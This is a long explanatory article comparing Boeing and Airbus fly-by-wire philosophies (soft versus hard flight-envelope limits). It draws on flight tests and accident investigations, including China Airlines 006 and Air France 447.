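Sidesticks like those in the Airbus A320 are not linked to each other, and they don't move to show what the autopilot is doing, so one pilot may not see how far the other is pulling. This matters most near a limit, because one pilot may be holding the aircraft there while the other tries to understand why it is flying so slowly.

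The two pilots can make conflicting inputs despite the linkage, contrary to what Bartley writes. The BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* describes a case from 5 April 2022, when the crew was flying an approach to Paris by hand with nothing visible outside. The copilot, surprised by a bank of 6 degrees, broke off the approach. Both pilots then worked the controls at the same time for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, they pushed and pulled against each other so hard that the two columns no longer moved together.

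The columns are built to separate in case one jams. The BEA's *Dual inputs* explains that this happens on the 777 when the opposing forces differ by 23 kilograms. The computers then use the average of the two column positions, so an equal push and pull cancel out. The captain had pushed because the nose was rising faster than he expected, without first announcing that he was taking control. The columns reconnected once the forces dropped, and the crew landed safely on another runway.

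After the incident, Air France searched five years of flight data from its 777s and 787s. It found no other case in which the columns had separated, but it found many brief overlaps between the two pilots' inputs, mostly as the aircraft lifted off or flared for landing. In 2022 the rate on its 777s was 0.4 per 1,000 flights, compared with 0.44 reported on its Airbus aircraft. The airline may have counted the two slightly differently, but the figures don't suggest that linked columns make overlapping inputs much rarer. Linked columns may still make the overlaps easier to notice, but even that is uncertain, because 777 pilots get no "dual input" warning as Airbus pilots do, and the BEA found that they reported far fewer of these events.

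### Three computers with three lanes each

The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing channels called lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same control laws at the same time. Within each computer, one lane sends out the results while the other two check it and can shut out a lane that gives a wrong answer. The three computers then compare their commands for each control surface, and each sends on the middle value. Four units, the actuator control electronics, turn these commands into signals that move the surfaces.

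This much redundancy lets an airline keep a slightly faulty aircraft in service. Bartley reports that a 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes, provided they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer failed.

The flight computers treat critical sensors in a similar way. For height above the ground, they use the middle of three radio altimeter readings. If one altimeter fails and the other two later disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both readings and adjust the functions that need that height.

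The system has three modes:

- In normal mode, all the protections work.
- In secondary mode, the flight computers still command the surfaces, but envelope protection is off. Losing all air data from both the main unit and its standby, for example, triggers this mode.
- In direct mode, the actuator control electronics take the pilots' inputs straight from the controls and bypass the flight computers. The aircraft handles much as it does in secondary mode.

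The system enters direct mode automatically if all three flight computers fail. The crew can also select it with the disconnect switch on the overhead panel, so 777 pilots can remove the computers from the controls with a single action, which A320 pilots cannot do. The switch cannot cancel one faulty protection and keep the others, and the crew still has to work out that the computers are the problem. If the electronics fail altogether, cables still connect the wheel to two spoiler panels on the wings, and cables also connect levers between the pilots to the stabilizer.

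None of this helps if every lane receives the same false data. On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 was climbing out of Perth on autopilot. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), the official Australian report, describes a low-airspeed message and a sideslip indicator that swung fully to the right. The airspeed display then showed the aircraft near both its overspeed limit and its stall speed. The nose pitched up. The crew disconnected the autopilot and regained control, but by then the aircraft had slowed and climbed above 41,000 feet, according to the FAA directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*.

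The fault was in the air data unit, which also measures acceleration. It had several accelerometers and was supposed to ignore any that failed. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper on the event, explains that a software error let the unit use readings from an accelerometer it had already identified as faulty. The primary flight computers and the autopilot used the resulting acceleration data. The error had been in the software from the start, and testing had missed it. The FAA ordered airlines to replace the software.

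An Airbus pilot can also disconnect the autopilot, so this recovery does not count as a success for soft limits. It shows that nine lanes protect against faults in the lanes themselves, but that the 777 relied on a single unit for data that all nine used.

### The pilot as final authority

In a press release for the Farnborough Air Show, Boeing (2000) wrote that its philosophy rests on the belief that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". It added that technology should help pilots, not replace them.

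The release gives several reasons. Frank Santoni, the 777's chief pilot, said that the aircraft is safer when the pilot can command its full capabilities. Boeing also cited research showing that people do complicated tasks better, especially under stress, when they can feel as well as see what is happening. Nine out of ten pilots had trained on a wheel and column, and Boeing said that converting a pilot to the 777 cost 18 to 32% less than converting one to a competing aircraft.

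The release was a sales document, and most of its reasons support the wheel and column more than soft limits. A manufacturer could link and back-drive the controls and still enforce hard limits. Only Santoni's first point directly addresses whether the pilot or the automation should have final authority, and the release includes no accident data to support it.

A better argument is that a hard limit leaves some of the aircraft's strength unused. Aviation Today (1999) pointed out that the wing can produce more than 2.5 g of lift in part of the flight envelope. When an aircraft pulls out of a descent at a steady speed, the height it loses is roughly proportional to 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the load factor. Pulling 3.5 g instead of 2.5 g would therefore cut the loss by 40%. The structure should survive that, perhaps with permanent damage, which a pilot about to hit a mountain would accept.

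Pilots can use the extra pull only at higher speeds, though. An aircraft needs about 1.6 times its level-flight stall speed to reach 2.5 g and almost 1.9 times to reach 3.5 g. Below the lower speed, the wing stalls before the aircraft reaches 2.5 g, and pulling harder makes things worse. So on a slow approach towards high ground, a 777 pilot gains nothing from the freedom to exceed 2.5 g and has to judge for themselves how close the wing is to stalling. Test pilots measured this trade-off against an Airbus in 1999.

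Soft limits depend on the pilot judging, within a few seconds, whether the heavy column is a sound warning or a false one, and whether the danger outside is worse than the one the computers are protecting against. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) gives reasons to doubt that pilots will always decide well. Its team studied airliners from four manufacturers, the 777 among them, after an A300 crashed at Nagoya in Japan while its crew and autopilot were working against each other. The team found that crews responded to emergencies in ways designers had not foreseen. Some had switched the autopilot on to recover from an upset, when designers expected them to switch it off and fly by hand. The team concluded that the industry needed to reassess its assumptions about pilot behaviour, and suggested that some pilots were losing confidence in their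 own flying compared with the automation.

An anonymous contributor to *Who has ultimate authority*, another forum thread, argues that aircraft systems have become so reliable that startled crews now cause more accidents than failed systems do. The contributor adds that the freedom to override has let pilots put sound aircraft in danger. The post names no cases, so it is more an argument than evidence.

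Pilots may also think they have more protection than they do. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow and hit the seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers. The 777's automatic throttle normally adds thrust if the speed gets close to the stall, but it was in a mode that leaves the thrust levers where the pilot put them. A hard limit on angle of attack would not have supplied the missing thrust. The NTSB recommended that Boeing's training manual explain and demonstrate when the automatic throttle gives no protection against low speed.

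Boeing has not always followed its principle. Some 777s have a tail-strike protection, which reduces the elevator's nose-up movement when the tail is about to hit the runway. The BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777-F registered F-GUOC* describes its activation on 22 May 2015, when an Air France freighter took off too slowly because its crew had got its weight wrong by 100 tonnes. The aircraft did not climb until the crew applied full thrust, and it crossed the far end of the runway at about 170 feet. Limiting the nose-up movement was probably right, since pulling harder at that speed would have risked a tail strike. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, departed much further from the principle.

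### The 787 and the 777-9

Boeing kept the 777's linked columns and soft limits for the 787, its next fly-by-wire airliner, which entered service in 2011. The 787's assistant chief pilot, Mark Feuerstein, told FlightGlobal that Boeing wanted continuity with the 777 so it could build on that aircraft's strengths and keep training costs down.

But the automation does more in an emergency. Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2012 that if both engines on a 787 fail, the autopilot stays engaged during automatic attempts to relight them, powered by a small wind-driven turbine. The crew can let the autopilot fly while they concentrate on the failure.

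Boeing's thinking about flight computers had also changed. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, a 2003 patent application by Yeh, proposed three computers, each with two lanes instead of three. The two lanes would use different processors and different compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions. A design flaw in one would then make the lanes disagree, and the computer would stop sending commands instead of sending wrong ones. The application describes a general layout, which the 787 may not follow in every detail.

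Boeing used airline crews to test its assumptions about pilots for the 777-9, the newest version of the 777. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes simulator sessions in which crews faced malfunctions without warning. Boeing used their responses to help validate the flight deck. More than 200 pilots from customer airlines took part over several years.

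## Flight tests comparing the two designs, 1999

The Air Line Pilots Association tried to settle part of this argument by flying both designs. A union committee, chaired by United Airlines captain Ron Rogers, practised the same emergency in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 and recorded how much height each aircraft lost. The union published the results in March 1999 in its position paper on pilot authority.

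The Air Line Pilots Association wants a protection system to give pilots easy access to the whole normal envelope. It also wants them to have a simple, intuitive way to exceed that envelope in an emergency, up to the limits of the structure or the wing. Airbus had largely met the first demand and Boeing the second, and the committee thought the best system would meet both.

The union supports its second demand with a landing accident as well as the example of the A300's unforeseen roll rate. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and began to skim over the water. The software blocked reverse thrust until it sensed weight on both main wheels, and by the time it did, too little runway was left to stop. Airbus later changed the logic so that weight on one wheel would partly extend the speed brakes, but it did not add the manual override that the union wanted. The Warsaw accident involved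 a landing interlock, not envelope protection, but with either, the pilot can do nothing if the designer's assumption is wrong.

### Pulling up from high ground

The committee chose to test escaping from high ground because the leading cause of fatal airline accidents was then crews flying sound aircraft into terrain. A ground proximity warning gives the crew 5 to 60 seconds, depending on the equipment. The pilot then applies full thrust and pulls up. In an aircraft with conventional controls, the standard technique was to raise the nose at 3 degrees per second to 15 to 20 degrees, and to stop raising it if the stick shaker started. A faster pull risked stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

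It is difficult to hold an aircraft by hand at exactly the angle of attack that triggers the stick shaker. In 1995 a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while its crew was trying to climb away. The accident report found that if the pilots had held that angle, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact. The union names Cali as an accident in which fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

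Airbus told pilots to pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the limit. No US airline followed this procedure in 1999, because none thought it prudent. Boeing told 777 pilots to raise the nose aggressively to 20 degrees while watching the display marker that shows where the stick shaker will start.

Four airline pilots flew the 777-300 at Seattle, and three of them flew the A330-200 at Toulouse. None was qualified on either type, but all three who flew the A330 had considerable experience on the A320. Each run started from a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot then pulled up either at roughly the standard rate or much harder, which in the A330 meant full back stick.

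| Aircraft | Pull | Load factor | Time below starting height | Height lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | 3.2° per second | 1.38 g | 7.8 s | 75–82 ft |
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | Full back stick, 6.0° per second | 1.44 g | 5.3 s | 35–52 ft |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | 3.2° per second | 1.76 g | 5.7 s | 68 ft |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | Full back stick, 5.5° per second | 1.83 g | 3.4 s | 40 ft |
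| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 4.0° per second | 1.6 g | 5.7 s | 50 ft |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 7.6° per second | 1.7 g | 4.8 s | 67 ft |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 3.5° per second | 1.8 g | 4.7 s | 80 ft |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | 6.0° per second | 2.25 g | 3.1 s | 60 ft |

The ranges for the A330 are there because the union's table and graph disagree.

In the A330, full back stick was better than a gentler pull on every measure. In the time the gentler pull took to bring the aircraft back to its starting height, full back stick took it 115 feet above that height on approach and 172 feet above it at 250 knots. Evans writes that in most accidents of this kind, about 100 feet is the difference between survival and death.

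A harder pull also helped the 777 at 300 knots, but on approach the aircraft lost more height at first. In that run the pilot raised the nose to about 30 degrees and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet, then stopped climbing at 105 knots with full thrust. In other hard pulls the nose overshot its target by 2 or 3 degrees. The run the pilots judged best was slightly gentler, at 4.9 degrees per second and 2.2 g, and ended with the nose exactly on the marker.

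The pilots' comments also favoured the Airbus technique. They found a target of 3 degrees per second impractical because no cockpit instrument shows the rate. In the A330 simulator, holding a precise nose attitude added to their workload, and they thought that time would be better spent working out where the ground was. They liked the 777 too, and found they could pull abruptly without fear of stalling or overstressing it.

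The committee concluded that the 777's soft limits had no distinct advantage in this manoeuvre, and that pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. It still preferred soft limits, a preference it described as subjective, because an unforeseen emergency might require the wing's full capability. Its union published the measurements even though they mostly favoured the Airbus design, which gave pilots less authority than the union wanted. United Airlines changed the escape procedure for its Airbus fleet as a result.

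The evidence is limited, though. Each row of the table is a single run, and the test cards for both aircraft list the escape manoeuvres under Rogers, who flew the A320 for a living. The flaps-up runs also started at different speeds in the two aircraft. The results are more useful for judging how hard to pull in each aircraft than for deciding which aircraft is better.

No run in the table reached 2.5 g, so the tests did not involve the load limit on which the two manufacturers differ. That limit matters little when a pilot only has to stop a descent. At 1,500 feet per minute an aircraft sinks 25 feet every second, and a steady 2.25 g pull stops that descent in about 8 feet. The 777 lost 60 feet, most of it while the load factor was still building up. Pulling 3.5 g instead of 2.5 g would save less than 3 feet.

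The extra load factor helps more if the pilot has to climb over a ridge. Three seconds into the pull, an aircraft at 3.5 g would be about 40 metres higher than one at 2.5 g. This assumes the aircraft is flying fast enough to pull 3.5 g and doesn't slow down, so it doesn't apply to the approach runs, where the wing produced no more than 1.7 g.

### The case for more than 2.5 g

The union's better argument for exceeding 2.5 g concerns high-speed upsets, in which the aircraft is already diving steeply. It cites a Boeing 727 simulator run in which the pilot pulled between 3.5 and 4 g. The aircraft lost more than 5,000 feet and levelled off less than 5,000 feet above the ground. If the altitude loss is proportional to 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the load factor in g, a pilot held to 2.5 g would have lost more than 8,000 feet and might have hit the ground.

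The union also argues that an aircraft light on fuel could withstand more than its nominal g limit. An A320 weighing 169,750 pounds needs about 424,000 pounds of lift to pull 2.5 g, and the 50% safety margin raises that to 637,000 pounds. At a weight of 130,000 pounds, 637,000 pounds of lift produces 4.9 g. But the union concedes, citing an Airbus engineering executive, that no engineering analysis supports that figure. The structure also carries loads other than lift. The engines weigh the same however much fuel is left, so their mounts carry almost twice the load at 4.9 g as at 2.5 g.

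### China Airlines 006

The union's real-life example is China Airlines flight 006. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP, a shortened 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its right outboard engine lost thrust. The National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

The lost thrust pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot turned the wheel further, until it reached its limit of about 23 degrees. The aircraft then began to roll right. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and never applied rudder. Evans writes that the autopilot disconnected on its own, but the board found that the captain disconnected it, 67 seconds after it had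 reached that limit. By then the aircraft was banked 64 degrees.

The captain became disoriented as the aircraft fell into cloud. It made a full roll, pitched almost 70 degrees below the horizon and dropped 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The flight recorder shows peaks of 4.8 g at about 30,600 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out below the clouds and he could see the horizon, and he levelled off at about 9,500 feet. Air loads had torn off the outer parts of the horizontal tail, including one whole outboard elevator and most of the other. Two of the 274 people aboard suffered serious injuries, and the aircraft landed at San Francisco.

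A hard limit would have kept the crew from pulling 5 g, but it isn't clear that they needed to. Suppose the aircraft was diving at 60 degrees and a steady 250 metres per second. With its wings level, it would lose about 2,500 feet in a 5 g pull-out and 6,000 feet at 2.5 g. If it started the pull-out at 19,000 feet, it would level off well above the sea in both cases. The hard pull also used up most of the aircraft's speed. The recorder later showed less than 100 knots, well below the stall speed of about 155. The accident does show that a 747 can survive 5 g.

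The upset might not have begun in an Airbus. Lauber, the Airbus safety chief, told Evans that an A340's low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. This is less certain than he made it sound. The 747 was still flying at 221 knots when its bank reached 64 degrees, so low-speed protection might have acted too late. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, so the protection would have triggered sooner.

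Bank protection gives Airbus a stronger argument. In normal law, an Airbus rolls back to 33 degrees of bank if nobody is holding the stick to one side. The 747 probably had enough roll control left to do the same, since the captain later turned the wheel almost 60 degrees, far more than the autopilot could. But a 777 would probably have avoided the upset too, because its computers apply rudder when an engine loses thrust and reduce a steep bank if the pilot lets go of the wheel. China Airlines 006 is therefore a good argument for bank protection and automatic rudder, but it is little help in choosing between hard and soft limits.

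Rogers doubted that prevention was enough. He pointed out that Airbus's own software includes a control law for abnormal attitudes, so its designers must have expected aircraft to leave the envelope occasionally. Severe wake turbulence from another aircraft could push an aircraft out of the envelope regardless of what the pilot or the computers had done.

### Overrides for a hard limit

The union wanted to keep Airbus's limits but let pilots override them. Its paper suggests a cut-out switch, within instinctive reach of the pilot, that would turn off all the protections. Rogers described a more gradual version to Evans, in which one press of a button on the sidestick would raise the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g and a second press would raise it to 3.5 g.

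The McDonnell Douglas MD-90 already had a control of this kind for engine thrust. A pilot gets emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar at the end of their normal travel. This continues the usual movement for adding power, so the pilot does not have to look for a switch.

The committee proposed making the 777 respond more like an Airbus. When the pilot pulled sharply, the computers would take the aircraft straight to its angle-of-attack or load limit, but the pilot could still pull past that limit. The committee also wanted the 777 to retract its speed brakes automatically during an escape maneuver, and asked for research into load limits that vary with weight, speed and balance.

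Lauber objected that another half g could take an aircraft from the edge of a stall into a full stall. He also saw no reason to let airline pilots fly in conditions they had never practised. He compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot controlling the brakes directly. Rogers replied that pilots can switch anti-skid off.

Lauber's first objection is strong at low speed, where the wing would stall first, but weaker in a fast dive, the case the union had in mind. Rogers's button would raise only the load limit, so it could not help a pilot whose aircraft was pushing its nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The cut-out switch could help, but only if the crew realised in time that the computer was wrong.

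Aviation Week's *Finding Common Ground* suggested in August 2000 that the best approach might combine features of both designs. Under an industry safety measure described in SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022), new aircraft should have low-speed and bank protection with either hard or soft limits. Airbus kept its hard limits and describes the protections as standard on every programme since the A320 (Airbus, 2023).

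### Sidesticks that push back

Airbus's choice of a sidestick may have forced it to use hard limits. The union's paper mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, which suggested that a rising force works poorly as a soft limit on a control that moves only a short distance.

An active sidestick could remove this obstacle because it contains motors that change its feel during flight. The A320's stick has only springs and dampers, so it feels the same near a stall as in cruise. *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) explains that such motors were too bulky when Airbus and Boeing designed their first fly-by-wire airliners. They have since become much smaller and lighter.

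Their design, from Delft University of Technology, gives the pilot five cues through an A320-style stick:

- a distinct step in force as the aircraft approaches a limit
- a stiffer spring for movements that would bring it closer to that limit
- a stick shaker at low speed
- a forward movement of the stick, to the position the pilot should hold, when low speed calls for a correction
- a movement that follows the computers' own nose-up command in an overspeed

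This idea leaves the hard limits in place, with no override, and uses the stick only to tell the pilot that a limit is near or already acting. It addresses an A320 problem that the union's tests did not cover: a pilot holding the stick back cannot feel whether the computers are carrying out the command. *Flying by Feeling*, a 2021 paper from the same university that evaluates three versions of the idea, warns that overruling a pilot's inputs can cause confusion about what the automation is doing, even with visual or spoken alerts.

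Trials with people at the controls have had mixed results. Ellerbroek, Rodriguez y Martin and colleagues (2015) tested force cues for stall and load-factor protection in addition to a hard limit. Participants liked the cues and correctly recognized when the system was limiting them, but they did not consistently notice changes in the aircraft's condition. A pilot who feels a limit without knowing why it is there may still respond wrongly.

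Van Baelen and colleagues review an experiment in which an active counter-force improved pilots' tracking more than a passive spring did. They also cite helicopter simulations in which a step in the force on the power lever marked the engine's limits and reduced the pilot's workload. But they say little published research demonstrates the benefits of such systems. In the doctoral thesis *Haptic Feedback for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen (2020) nevertheless urges manufacturers to put force feedback on the flight deck.

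A display can give some of the same information. De Rooij, Van Baelen and colleagues added the limits on speed, load factor, angle of attack and bank to a standard Airbus flight display in *Supplementing Haptic Feedback Through the Visual Display of Flight Envelope Boundaries* (2020). Such a display would also give pilots a load-factor reading, which most airliners lacked when the union wrote its paper.

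Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* that many combat aircraft already have active sidesticks, but that the details are often not public. They connected a commercial active stick to a simulated F-16, and their results are preliminary. They list failures of the stick itself among the problems still to solve.

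Active sticks also depend on the same sensors as the limits they signal. If a false reading shows the wing close to a stall, a stick like the Delft one could move forward in the pilot's hand, much as a faulty stick pusher does. The pilot could overpower the stick and raise the nose if the limit were soft, but pulling harder would make no difference if it were hard.

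## Air France 447: protection withdrawn when the sensors failed

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked its airspeed probes for about a minute. The flight computers detected the bad data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control law without stall protection. From then on the pilots had almost complete authority over an aircraft whose engines and control surfaces worked normally.

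Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and recovered the flight recorders in May 2011. The BEA published its final report in July 2012.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge. The copilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other had 4,479.

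An A330 calculates its airspeed using three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe has a heater, but high cloud can contain more ice crystals than the heater can melt. The crystals then partly block the tube, so the measured pressure and the calculated speed both drop.

The computers normally use the middle of the three measured airspeeds. They also check whether that value has dropped by more than 30 knots in one second, in case two probes ice up together. An aircraft would have to decelerate at about 1.6 g to lose speed that fast. On flight 447, two of the measured speeds fell sharply at almost the same time, and this check triggered the change to alternate law.

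| Seconds after autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control law changes from normal to alternate; the pilot flying takes over and pulls the stick back |
| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, and again about three seconds later |
| 11 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds; the nose is rising towards 11° |
| 31 | The left airspeed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots |
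| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 60 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet soon afterwards |
| 97 | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40° |
| 252 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
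| 263 | The recordings end |

The aircraft lost speed as it climbed. Without thrust or drag, *v*²/2 + *gh* stays constant, where *v* is the speed through the air, *h* the height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft that starts at 460 knots and climbs 3,000 feet would therefore slow to about 380. Flight 447 slowed more than this because of drag. Its thrust was also too low for level flight at first, because the automatic throttle had been slowing the aircraft slightly when it disconnected, and the thrust setting then stayed fixed.

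The pilots needed to do little. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without any stick inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and height would hardly have changed.

In the last recorded second, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was descending about as fast as it was moving forward. Ignoring wind, the air met the wing at roughly 60 degrees.

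### What alternate law removed

The version of alternate law on flight 447 had no limits on angle of attack, pitch, bank or speed. It kept the load factor limit, which does not prevent a stall.

It also made the stick work differently in pitch and roll. In pitch, the stick still commanded a load factor, so the aircraft held its path with almost no help, but in roll it moved the controls directly, and the pilot had to correct every disturbance himself. The pilot flying made large movements in both, almost from stop to stop in roll. He may have had trouble adjusting to the difference.

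Automatic trim also kept working, so the pilot did not have to pull harder on the stick as speed fell, which would have been a warning. Certification authorities had accepted this because normal law protects against stalls. In alternate law that protection was gone, but the trim still removed the warning. An A330 in this state with too little thrust will eventually stall even if nobody touches the stick. On flight 447 the stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until impact.

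The markers for the lowest safe speeds also disappeared from the airspeed displays. The crew received a message that protections were lost, with a maximum speed but no minimum.

### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack value exceeds a threshold that falls as the Mach number rises. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the angle of attack is about 1.5 degrees below that threshold, so moderate turbulence can set off the warning.

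The false speed readings probably cut the first stall warnings short. When all three Mach readings fell sharply, the angle of attack needed to trigger the warning rose to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still close to a stall.

A different rule later silenced the stall warning. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The angle-of-attack vanes need enough airflow to line up with it, and without this rule the warning could go off falsely on the ground. Flight 447 was moving much faster than 60 knots, but the air was meeting its forward-facing probes from far below, so they measured too little pressure and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots.

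The warning therefore stopped as the stall deepened. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. It returned ten times before the end of the flight. On at least two of those occasions he pulled the stick back, which silenced it again. A pilot who trusted the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

This flaw did not cause the accident. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, and recovery was doubtful by the time the warning stopped. The flaw probably hindered the captain most, since he returned to the cockpit just as the warning became intermittent and never identified the stall.

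### Surprise, displays and sidesticks

The pilot flying may have first pulled back on the stick to regain height that he had not lost. The A330 corrects its altitude reading for Mach number, so the false speeds also made the reading drop by about 300 feet and indicate a descent. The BEA attributes the size of the pull to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

The investigation could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back on his sidestick. He had wanted to climb out of the cloud before the failure, and the aircraft's rolling may have absorbed his attention. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learn to fear overspeed, and he could have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of it. About a minute after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", reduced thrust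 to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes.

The displays gave him little indication that he was wrong. The computers had a specific check for blocked probes but displayed no message when it triggered. The crew saw only a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic throttle. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The investigators cite laboratory research, including work by Scannella (2011), suggesting that pilots under a heavy visual workload can disregard even critical sounds.

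The flight director, a pair of guidance bars in the middle of the main display, made things worse. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and reappeared whenever two of the readings agreed. At first they were set to return the aircraft to its cruising altitude, but about 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected they switched to holding a climb, initially of 6,000 feet per minute. When the continuous stall warning began, they indicated a slight nose-up correction. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never started that procedure.

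Because the sidesticks were not linked, the other pilot could not feel how far back the pilot flying was pulling, and at night he could not easily see his colleague's hand. He noticed the climb on his instruments and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. A linked column might have shown the other pilot that the pilot flying had started pulling back again. Later, each pilot took control from the other without announcing it.

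### How other crews reacted

The BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. All 13 aircraft remained within the flight envelope. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

These crews kept control, although none appears to have carried out the procedure or switched off the flight director, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and five crews descended after hearing it. But in a wider set of 17 accounts, many crews said the warning had surprised them and tended to consider it inconsistent with the situation.

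One earlier crew came closer to losing control. On 12 November 2003, after at least two probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled their sticks back, one of them all the way. Over four minutes the load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g. The stall warning sounded several times, and the pilots responded by pushing the sticks hard forward, which is probably why the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

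The sensor failure was survivable, and most crews responded calmly. But it was not unusual that flight 447's crew didn't respond to the first brief warnings, and the investigators thought other crews might well do the same.

### Three explanations

Stall protection might not have saved flight 447 even if it had stayed active, though its loss is one explanation for the crash. The angle-of-attack vanes were working well enough, but the stall angle also depends on the Mach number, and the computers had no reliable Mach reading for about half a minute. Given a falsely low reading, the protection could have set its limit too high, as the stall warning apparently did.

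The argument is stronger for the period after that. Two of the three speeds were correct again at least five seconds before the continuous stall warning began, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law. Restoring the protection then might well have prevented the stall. But having the computers restore it automatically would also carry a risk. In two of the 13 earlier cases, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

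Another explanation is that years of protection had left crews unprepared to fly without it. The pilot flying may have shared what the BEA calls a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Airbus's training manual said the protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. Both copilots had practised approaches to a stall only in basic training and when they qualified on the A320, at low altitude and expecting the warning. An internal Air France review in 2006 found weak handling skills among some long-haul pilots and some who had trained directly for airline flying.

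But crews without Airbus-style protection have made similar mistakes. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 forgot to switch on the probe heating, which led to a false high speed reading. They believed it and pulled the nose up. They then mistook the stick shaker for high-speed buffeting, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. In February 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop also responded to a stick shaker in a way that stalled the aircraft. Protection may have made it easier for airlines to neglect stall training, but pilots of other aircraft were not well prepared either.

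The third explanation, a badly designed handover, has the most direct support in the record. Within a few seconds the crew faced a different roll response, frozen thrust, false altitudes and a list of messages that did not identify the cause. The guidance bars then reappeared and were soon set to hold a climb. Each of these made it harder to see that the aircraft needed only small corrections. The 13 other crews came through handovers of this kind without crashing, but they did so by improvising, since none followed the written procedure.

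These explanations are compatible. Better-trained pilots could have managed the same handover, and this crew might have coped if the handover had been clearer. The aircraft was certified on the assumption that a crew with basic skills and the right training would recognize the failure and apply the procedure, but Air France and Airbus already had evidence that crews often didn't.

### Changes to training and equipment

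Air France had trained all three pilots for unreliable airspeed in the previous 15 months, but the exercise was very different from the accident. It took place just after takeoff, in normal law and without alarms. Pilots knew it was coming and said it caused little or no surprise. Simulators also could not reproduce a full stall realistically, because manufacturers supplied data only for the known flight envelope.

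The industry knew about part of this problem. At a conference in 2008, Airbus warned airlines about startled crews and the risk of stalling at high altitude. After the Colgan Air crash, the NTSB recommended simulators good enough to teach recovery from a full stall. An international working group led by the Royal Aeronautical Society also called for repeated upset training throughout a pilot's career, with exercises that take pilots by surprise. Since March 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise two skills in a simulator: recovering from full stalls and upsets, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed.

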